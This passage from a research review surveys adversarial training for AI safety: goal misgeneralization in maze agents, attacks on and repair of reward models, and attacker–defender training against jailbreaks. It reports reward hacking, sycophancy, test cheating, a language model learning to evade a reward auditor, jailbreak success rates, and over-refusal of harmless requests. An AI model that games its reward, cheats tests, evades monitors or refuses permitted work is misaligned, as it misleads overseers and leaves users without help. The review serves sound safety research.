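Longer training was a poor substitute for an adversary. In the dish world, domain randomization eventually overcame the proxy when one level in 1,000 distinguished it from the intended goal. At lower rates, domain randomization still did worse after 1,500 million training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Training with an adversary takes longer per step because the policy also runs in levels it isn't trained on. A run in either cheese world took about 80 minutes with an adversary and 40 without.

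The average scores don't show where an agent fails. For the corner world, the researchers took one trained agent per setting and moved the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze. Agents from the better methods found it in more positions, but some still failed at certain ones. A worst-case guarantee would rule out these failures, so training had not solved the game.

### Where the adversaries fail

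If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, level replay has none to store and the main version of ACCEL has none to copy, so neither can make them more common. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random square, ACCEL taught the intended goal even from such a mix. Whoever writes those edits must already realize that the position of the cheese should vary. This takes less knowledge than identifying the proxy goal, but in a realistic environment it still requires a good idea of what might change after release.

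A poor estimate of regret caused a different failure. In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate relies on the learner having done well on the level at least once. With only three chests and ten keys, a learner that chases keys will rarely open the chests quickly by chance. Its best score so far is then close to its usual score, so the estimated regret is low even though the true regret is high. As a result, the adversary didn't make those levels more common.

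An extreme version of this could happen in the corner world. If a mouse has never found the cheese in a certain maze, its best and average scores there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero, while its true regret may be close to one. An estimate based on past performance can therefore miss the levels where a habit is most firmly established.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should also make a more capable adversary. The keys-and-chests result suggests that this depends on the regret estimate also improving. ACCEL explores more levels than level replay, and it was the best method in the study when given exact regret. With the max-latest estimate, its greater flexibility seems to have made it do worse than level replay.

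The researchers also gave both kinds of adversary the simpler task of minimising the learner's return. In the corner and keys worlds, these adversaries failed to prevent goal misgeneralization, and the learners did badly even in ordinary levels. For most training mixes in the corner world, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes drawn at random. The share of unsolvable mazes fell to around half as distinguishing levels became more common. The researchers think the main cause of the failures was a lack of reward to learn from. These adversaries had no feasibility limit like FARR's, so the experiment does not show how a return-minimising adversary would do if it could use only solvable mazes.

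### How earlier training shapes the goal

When several goals fit the training levels, the one the learner picks up can depend on how prominent each is in its input. In the main dish world experiments, the mouse's input encoded the position of the cheese once and that of the dish six times. When it encoded the dish only once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low rates of distinguishing levels. Encoding the dish more times made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seekers but made little difference to the regret-based methods, which suggests that the adversary can partly make up for a proxy being easier to learn.

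Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice across more than 100 training sequences. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

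The agents mostly behaved consistently in these tests, although nothing in training required them to. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, one per object, correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross chose crosses of other colours over red objects of other shapes, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly chose the red objects.

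Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and later learned to reach a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When training on a goal g has run its course, the value of any object x has changed by

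$$\Delta v(x)=\big(v_{\max}-v(g)\big)\,\frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)}.$$

Here v(g) is the goal's value at the start of the stage, and $v_{\max}$, about 1.43 in the fit, is the value at which learning stops. The function k measures how similarly the network treats two objects. If an agent already values red, the red cross starts the stage with a higher value, so the first bracket is small and the agent stops learning before it values crosses very much.

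The table applies the formula with their fitted similarities, starting from zero.

| Feature | Trained on red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.60 |

Both agents value the red cross at 1.43, so the second stage of training can't distinguish them. But the model predicts that when they have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, which neither has seen before, the first will favour the blue cross and the second the red ring.

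On training sequences the model had not been fitted to, its average prediction error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. A version that included both goals but not their order had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full model's. Order therefore matters less overall, although it can change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals share a feature.

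In the two-stage runs above, the old goal was absent from the second stage, so the agent lost no reward by continuing to value it. Brown and Young also trained agents in mazes with a distractor, an object that earns no reward. In their model, each update still raises the value of the goal's features, but it also lowers the value of the distractor's features, and does so more strongly the more often the agent chooses the distractor. A maze with cheese in one place and an empty dish in another works the same way. If the model is right, an adversary meant to remove an old goal should keep that goal in view and within reach, where the learner loses reward by pursuing it.

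The agents in this study all had the same kind of network, with 4.8 million parameters, and each training sequence ran only once. No adversary chose their mazes, so the study does not test whether a regret-based adversary can remove a goal taught in an earlier stage. That question is important for language models because they go through several stages of training with different objectives.

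## Can adversaries repair the learned reward models used to train language models?

Max-min training limits how far the learner exploits a flawed proxy, such as a reward model, but does not correct the proxy. Researchers have also used adversaries to find and correct a reward model's errors.

### How people's choices become a score

To collect training data for a reward model, developers show people a prompt x and two answers, and record which answer they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score R(x, y) of answer y. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

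$$L=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The function σ turns the difference in score into a predicted probability that a person would choose $y_w$. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

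This loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset. Suppose the courier firm asks customers to choose between pairs of doorstep photographs, and the better deliveries in the sample also tend to show a doormat. A reward model could then fit the choices about equally well by rewarding well-placed parcels or by rewarding doormats. If it rewards doormats, a driver can score highly by photographing an empty one. Anyone can see that this is a mistake. It is harder to judge whether a parcel behind the bins is better than one at a neighbour's house if no pair compares them, because only the customers can say which they prefer.

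*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but whose scores diverged on other data. Models that started from different pretrained networks agreed less than models that shared one. Averaging an ensemble of reward models, a baseline in the max-min experiments, can therefore cancel only the errors its members don't share. Averaging reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

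### Answers on which two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use such disagreements to look for errors. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂:

1. Train an adversary, itself a language model, to write answers that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low.
2. Keep the answers that R₁ scores above the starting model's average and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
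3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer from the starting model, and label the ordinary answer as the preferred one. Nobody reads either answer.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The researchers then attack the new model in the same way. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded.

The adversary's reward for an answer is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

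where T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the bottom line always pays less. Both scores are in standard deviations from the mean, and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10 and T = 0, an answer that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ earns the adversary 21 points. An answer that scores 2 and 1.5 earns −13. The large λ matters because two reward models can disagree about how good a good answer is. When the researchers weighted R₁ and R₂ equally, the attack's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

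They also attacked three leading reward models, counting an attack as successful if the model gave a higher score to the answer that human annotators judged worse. The attacks succeeded on 100% of pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for an Nvidia model with 70 billion and 79% for an Nvidia model with 340 billion, with about 50 pairs per model. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in 13–20% of cases. Many of the higher-scoring answers had obvious defects, such as nonsense in the middle of the text.

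In the training experiments, both the reward models and the language models were based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One test simulated human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When language models were trained with an ordinary reward model, the true quality of their answers peaked after about 50 steps and then declined, while that reward model's score kept rising. With real human preference data, quality under the ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps, whereas language models trained with Adv-RM's reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps.

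In the simulated test, Adv-RM reached a best quality only slightly higher than an ordinary reward model did, so a developer who stops ordinary training at the right step gets almost the same result. Finding that step, however, requires some measure of true quality. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs are so similar.

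The labels in step 3 rest on the assumption that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly enough about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the simulated test. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among the adversary's answers, which supports the assumption, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore almost no help in predicting which of two reasonable answers people would prefer.

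Adv-RM is therefore suited to the empty doormat but not to the choice between the bins and the neighbour. Suppose R₁ gives high scores to parcels behind the bins and R₂ gives high scores to parcels at a neighbour's house. The method can record whichever location the target model scores highly as an error, even though no customer has expressed a preference between the two. It also misses any error that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulated test, the two models started from the same network and differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors.

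### An auditor that withholds reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a small second network, the *auditor*, to detect when a language model is exploiting it. The language model is the adversary, which they call the *hacker*. The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and outputs A, the estimated probability that an answer's score did not come from exploiting the reward model.

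The hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × ln A, minus a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language. A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is honest. The ln A term lowers the reward by 0.05 points when A is 90% and by 1.15 points when A is 10%. The hacker therefore gains most from answers that score highly and escape detection.

The auditor learns from answers that people preferred in the original dataset, which count as honest, and answers that the hacker writes, which count as exploits. No one has to judge any new answers. The program also stores up to 1,000 past exploits that fooled the auditor and mixes them into later training so that the auditor doesn't forget them. This is a form of fictitious play, the method described earlier in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history.

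In the second stage, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

with γ set to 2 or 3. In one test, the auditor's average output was 0.82 for honest answers and 0.19 for exploits with similarly high scores. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward and one rated 0.19 keeps 4%. The formula needs scores that are never negative, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward the exploit.

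Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, in three settings. In the first, they measured *sycophancy*, the share of cases in which the model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. In the second, the model writes summaries and can raise its score by making them longer. In the third, it writes programs and can cheat on the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

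| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Overlap with reference summary | Test cheating | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Reward model alone | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| With KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Ensemble | 52.8% | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
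| With auditor | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

With the reward model alone, the score and the true quality diverged after about 1,000 steps in programming, 3,500 in summarising and 4,000 in the sycophancy test. Adding the auditor kept them much closer throughout training.

Given one honest answer and one exploit, the auditor rates the honest one higher in only 79% to 84% of cases, depending on the setting. Some of its training labels are probably wrong too, because the hacker sometimes writes a good answer. In a later experiment, checks confirmed that 71% of the exploits the hacker found were real.

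An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also doesn't help much with a very different one. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected padded summaries well, but they were little better than chance at detecting cheating on programming tests (58%, where guessing gives 50%). With a sycophancy-trained auditor in the programming setting, the cheating rate was 48.2%, almost the same as with a KL penalty alone. The runs with the auditor also included a KL penalty, so the auditor itself may have contributed very little.

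*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) raises a more general objection to adding monitors: a reward model combined with a monitor is just another imperfect reward function that the language model is trained to maximise. This applies to the gated reward because the auditor is frozen in the second stage. Beigi and colleagues reply that the auditor has faced a hacker that was trying to evade it, whereas an ordinary language model in training is not. But training reinforces whatever passes the gate, so the language model can learn to evade the auditor without trying to.

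In all three settings, the auditor reduced exploitation towards the starting model's level but never below it. This is consistent with its training, which uses the answers people preferred in the original data as examples of honest answers. The auditor can therefore detect habits that reinforcement learning adds, but if the raters themselves preferred flattery, it would learn to classify flattery as honest.

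### Changes that should never raise a score

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) alter an existing answer in a way that should not improve it, and penalise the reward model if the score goes up. This avoids having to guess which answers are bad. The same method works for search engines, where a passage should not rank higher because someone inserted an unrelated sentence.

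Their combined training uses four kinds of alteration. A program makes typing errors, swaps in words that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score, or inserts an unrelated sentence. It also shifts the numbers that represent the text inside the model in the direction that increases the training loss, much as the image attacks described earlier shift pixels. For the first three, the penalty is

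$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where y′ is the altered answer and w sets the strength of training. If an unrelated sentence raises the score from 1.0 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.09w. If the score falls, there is no penalty. For the fourth, people's original choice remains the correct label. The reward model learns from its ordinary loss and these penalties together.

The next table gives attack success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the first three rows, the attacker can make up to 512 edits to an answer that people rejected, and succeeds if the edited answer outscores the one people chose. In the last row, the attacker inserts a sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

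| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another. Combined training did not include attacks that swap in words another language model suggests to fit the context. It raised the average number of edits these attacks needed from 49 to 83, but nearly all of them still succeeded.

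Weak tests can miss a model's vulnerabilities. Against a search model trained heavily on typing errors, typing-error attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the attacker ran a small search for them and 78% with a larger one. A bigger reward model is not necessarily safer. Among three Skywork models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

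Tamber and colleagues then used their reward models to train Llama language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At both sizes, models trained with more robust reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model. Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, compared the 8-billion-parameter models' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, it chose the model whose reward model had medium-strength combined training in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With a penalty twice as strong, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

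These gains are statistically significant but small, and a language model was the judge. Staying closer to the starting model does not seem to explain them by itself. Doubling the KL penalty also keeps the language model closer, but with the ordinary reward model it lowered the win rate against the starting model from 55.5% to 52.5%. The comparisons used finished models trained for a single pass through the prompts, so they don't show how much longer training could run before the score and true quality diverged.

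Stronger adversarial training can make a reward model slightly worse at predicting human choices. For the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the loss on held-out human preferences was 0.157 with ordinary training, 0.154 with medium-strength adversarial training and 0.158 with high-strength adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 0.184 with ordinary training to 0.182 with high-strength training. Language models trained with the high-strength reward model did about as well as those trained with the medium-strength one, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not fully predict how well it works for training language models.

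The method adds information from its designers, who know that typing errors and unrelated sentences don't make an answer better. Like knowing that an artefact in a dog photograph is irrelevant, this can rule out some mistaken goals. A reward model that passes the doormat test for the courier firm would give no extra points for a doormat in the picture, but would still have no basis for choosing between the bins and the neighbour. The rule can also be wrong in some cases, since changing one word may correct a factual error.

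In a related method, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to search for variants of an answer that should keep its label as preferred or rejected but that the reward model scores wrongly. The variants' labels come from choices people have already made. They then fine-tune the reward model on a small number of these variants and report an average gain in robustness of 35–45%, with no loss of quality on ordinary data.

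### Reward models still reward nonsense

A reward model should at least reject meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text, readable or not. The attack needed access only to the reward model's scores, not its parameters.

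In two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Their average scores were 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5, although the texts were strings of fragments that did not answer the prompts. Attacks on a similar reward model based on Qwen succeeded in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases.

Random strings scored −3.4 on average, and none beat GPT-5. The reward model already rejects random text, so training it to do so would have achieved little. The high scores appear only after a search. They can also depend on length. In one version of the attack, cutting off the last eighth of the text reduced the average score from over 30 to about 7.

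Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such gibberish, because it starts from a model that writes sensibly and usually penalises large departures from that model. Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty. They didn't test any reward model with the defences described above, and they leave adversarial training on their examples to future work. Adv-RM's adversary writes in natural language, so its search may never reach these failures. They are the easiest kind to label, since everyone agrees that gibberish is a bad answer, yet a leading reward model still had them in 2026.

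### Asking people about what the adversary finds

For some tasks, repairing a reward model mostly means removing recognisable errors. *Process reward models* check a chain of reasoning step by step, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes training one against a model that learns to produce errors the reward model misses. A wrong step in a proof is wrong whatever the user wants, so the adversary's examples can be labelled correctly without considering anyone's preferences.

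When the goal itself is unclear, someone has to supply the missing preference. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an adversary could search for answers on which the reward model and human annotators disagree. Bukharin and colleagues consider this too expensive, so they label their pairs automatically. But they add only about 1,000 pairs in each round, and people could judge that many. The adversary would then act like Regan and Boutilier's program, which chooses the questions whose answers would most improve the policy. It would also need a different reward, because Adv-RM selects answers that are almost certainly bad, and having a person confirm this adds little information. A question about the bins and the neighbour is worth asking because the firm can't predict the answer.

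## Does training a language model against an attacker make its behaviour safer?

"Be helpful but do no harm" is an underspecified instruction because it doesn't settle what to do when the two goals conflict. Most requests don't reveal which interpretation a language model has learned. A model that refuses whenever a request contains an alarming word and a model that bases refusals on the user's apparent intent will both share a soup recipe and refuse to help with a bomb. Their responses differ when someone asks how to kill the weeds in a lawn, or asks for something harmful in innocent words. An attacker can supply many such cases for training.

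### Redwood Research's injury filter

People did most of the attacking in an early experiment, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022). The system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence that did not introduce any physical injury. One language model wrote candidate sentences. A smaller one filtered them by estimating how likely each was to introduce an injury and rejecting it if the estimate was above a threshold.

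Contractors labelled each example as injurious, not injurious or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training. They trained a first filter on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious sentences that the filter let through, which produced 1,492 training examples. In the second, another language model paraphrased these sentences, which produced 12,514. In the third, contractors wrote more sentences with the help of a software tool, which produced 4,904. The researchers trained a new filter after each round.

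"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" reports a test of filters meant to block sentences describing injuries in stories. Of about 100,000 ordinary examples, 2,447 described an injury. The filter trained before the adversarial training began missed two of these, and so did the final one. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold, not from the adversarial training. The final filter rejected any sentence it rated as more than 0.18% likely to describe an injury, and so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This does little harm in a story, because the model writing it can produce another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. It would be a bigger problem in a chatbot, where users would have harmless questions refused.

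Adversarial training made the filter harder to attack. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Four months later, Ziegler reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had wanted a filter that, as far as they could tell, never failed. Ziegler concluded that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that explicitly described a violent death but that the filter rated 0.10% likely to be injurious. The contractors had mostly written borderline examples, often repeating the same tactics, and the team had updated the filter only once while collecting the last set. Ziegler suspected that the filter had largely learned to recognise telltale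 signs of these particular attacks.

A filter can also fail because it doesn't understand a sentence, and that kind of failure is little evidence of whether a more capable model would pursue the intended goal. Ziegler suggested updating the model much more often and training the model that writes the text, rather than a filter. More recent studies do both and use a second language model as the attacker.

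### One round of joint training

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a defender in alternation at Microsoft. Their method, AdvGRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The attacker had already practised against a fixed model, because a defender learns little from repelling a beginner. One round goes as follows:

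1. The program freezes the defender. For each harmful objective, the attacker writes eight requests.
2. The defender answers each request. A judge, the language model GPT-4.1, gives each answer a score A between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful objective. It also scores the requests themselves, so that the attacker doesn't drift to an easier objective.
3. GRPO adjusts the attacker to make requests with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
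4. After ten such steps, the program freezes the attacker and trains the defender. Half of the defender's tasks are harmful objectives, which the attacker turns into requests, and half are ordinary harmless requests.
5. The defender earns 1 − A for its answer to a harmful request. For its answer to a harmless one, it earns a score H between 0 and 1, which is high if the answer is relevant and detailed.
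6. After ten steps, the players swap again. Training lasts up to 500 steps.

### Why refusing everything has to lose

If the defender trained only on harmful requests, it could earn a perfect score by refusing everything, since a refusal has A = 0. Including harmless requests prevents this. Refusing a harmless request has H = 0, so a defender that refuses everything averages 0.5. A defender that fully complies with everything also averages 0.5, because it earns 0 on the harmful half and 1 on the harmless half. A defender can average 1 only if it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

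This reward is better at preventing a collapse into refusal than at reversing one. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of responses, so if the defender refuses a harmless request all eight times, the scores are equal and the defender learns nothing from that group.

Training a language model against an attacker can make it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The defence nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model also stopped answering almost all of the harmless requests in XSTest that look harmful. The share it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

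In Self-RedTeam, the attacker also receives harmless requests and rewrites them to look dangerous. It earns a reward if the defender refuses one, so it searches for harmless requests that the defender refuses as well as harmful ones that the defender answers.

They prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible request is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, and it counts any score of zero or more as safe. At equilibrium, no request can lead to a negative score, because the attacker would send that request and the defender would do better by always refusing. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) requires the defender to give the best reply to each request separately, which extends the guarantee from the average score of the defender's answers to every answer it might give.

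Both proofs assume the defender can refuse, and a defender that refuses everything satisfies both guarantees. The proofs also define safety by the judge's scores, even when the judge is wrong, and they don't cover a defender whose training stops before equilibrium.

The attacker doesn't determine what counts as harmful either. In these studies, the original requests come from datasets that already label them as harmful or harmless. Wen and colleagues use a judge that can also rate an answer "controversial", and they chose to count that rating as harmful. A designer who disagrees with such choices has to change the labels, because training against a better attacker will only make the model follow them more thoroughly.

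### Are the two sides' aims exact opposites?

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker gains what the defender loses, apart from some extra rewards for following the format and keeping the original intent. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research group FAIR, argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) that this makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker in a zero-sum game can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then gets little practice with requests it might misjudge.

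The AdvGame method gives the attacker the defender's rewards, but with harmless and harmful requests swapped. For a harmless request, the defender earns a reward for helping, and the attacker earns one if the defender instead gives a *deflection*, a safe answer on a related subject. For a harmful request, the defender earns a reward for deflecting, and the attacker earns one if the defender helps. The table shows how this changes the payoffs for a harmful request, using simplified scores of 0 and 1.

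| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker is rewarded as much for making the defender produce gibberish as for making it give harmful help. With swapped rewards, the attacker gains only by making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. Robey and colleagues made a similar change for image classifiers, where the usual loss rewarded the adversary for perturbations that caused no errors.

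AdvGame uses separate models for the two players, whereas Self-RedTeam trains one model in both roles. Using one model takes less memory, but Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues add that the two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the defender trained with AdvGame gave harmful answers to 8.5% of them, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame also differs in that its judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, and both players generate their training text with a moving average of their recent parameters. AdvGame's harmful-answer rate was 30.8% with a judge that scored single answers, and 49.5% without the averaging, which is higher than Self-RedTeam's.

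A version closer to Self-RedTeam, which used GRPO but kept the separate players and swapped rewards, reached 22.3%. This suggests that at least one of those two changes helps, but doesn't show which one. MAGIC also has separate players but keeps the zero-sum safety rewards. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists rates of 19.8% for MAGIC and 44.2% for Self-RedTeam on the same test. Separate players can therefore do much better than self-play while keeping the zero-sum game, although MAGIC's attacker also had the advantage of earlier training on written examples.

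Training the attacker matters less than one might expect. In AdvGame's mathematics, the defender's best answer to each request doesn't depend on the attacker, which only determines which requests the defender practises on. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker to follow the required format but not to get better at attacking, the share of the defender's answers that were harmful rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, another standard test.

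Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model. Self-play reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for training on a fixed set of attacks. On DAN, a collection of attack prompts from the internet, the two rates were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

### Safety and helpfulness side by side

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after each kind of training. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave a harmful answer, and the last two show how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful. DACE is Yu and colleagues' method.

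| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 18.8% → 8.1% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
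| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 18.8% → 4.7% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| DACE | 70.1% → 6.8% | 36.3% → 2.4% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 94.0% |

The studies used different judges and settings, so the same original model has a rate of 69.6% on WildJailbreak in one study and 86.4% in another. The change within a row is therefore more informative than the differences between rows.

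Every method made the model much safer on these tests, and most made it refuse only a few more harmless requests. In the two AdvGRPO rows, training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender, but it refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 4.4% for the defender trained against the smaller attacker.

The increase in refusals of harmless requests can be much larger for other models. AdvGame reduced harmful answers by Llama 3.1 8B on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model also answered fewer of the harmless requests there (69.9%, down from 98.8%). On XSTest, the same model answered more harmless requests (88.0%, up from 84.4%), so a single test of over-refusal can miss the problem. Results also vary between research teams. Liu and colleagues report that Llama answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after Self-RedTeam training, but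 Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8% when they ran the published code.

A model can also answer every harmless request and still give worse answers. In a test of conversational quality, judges preferred the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to GPT-4o's in 36.9% of cases. After self-play alone, this fell to 21.0%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised it to 38.1%, but the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Self-play without the hidden reasoning that Self-RedTeam normally uses gave a preference rate of 37.7% and a harmful-answer rate of 30.8%. The loss of quality therefore seems to come mainly from the reasoning format rather than from self-play itself.

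### Attackers not met in training

The tests above use fixed lists of prompts, but a real attacker can see the defender's answers and try again. Yu and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2.5-7B against five automated attackers that none of the defenders had trained with, and against a sixth that spreads its attack over several messages. GPT-4o, which supplied no training rewards, judged the answers to the first five. The table gives the share of harmful objectives for which the attack succeeded.

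| Defender | No attacker, plain harmful requests | Average of the five attackers | Strongest of the five | Attack over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 38.3% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 30.3% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 12.2% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

The gains carry over to unfamiliar attackers, so these defenders have learned more than how to recognize the attacks they trained on. But they fail far more often against these attackers than on fixed prompts. DACE's defender gave harmful answers to 2.4% of HarmBench's fixed attacks, while the five attackers succeeded about a quarter of the time on average.

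How well the gains carry over also depends on the kind of attack. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame's defender only against attacks in natural language. Two unfamiliar attackers that write readable text succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original model, but 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against the defender. An attacker that adds unreadable strings still succeeded against the defender in 25.3% of cases, down from 61.6%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against this attacker, limiting its success rate to 23.4%.

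An attacker that uses only a few strategies leaves gaps in the defender's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker relied on a narrower range of strategies as training went on. They think this may explain why their defender still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the DAN prompts, down from 39.3% before training. Rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording mostly changed its phrasing rather than its strategy.

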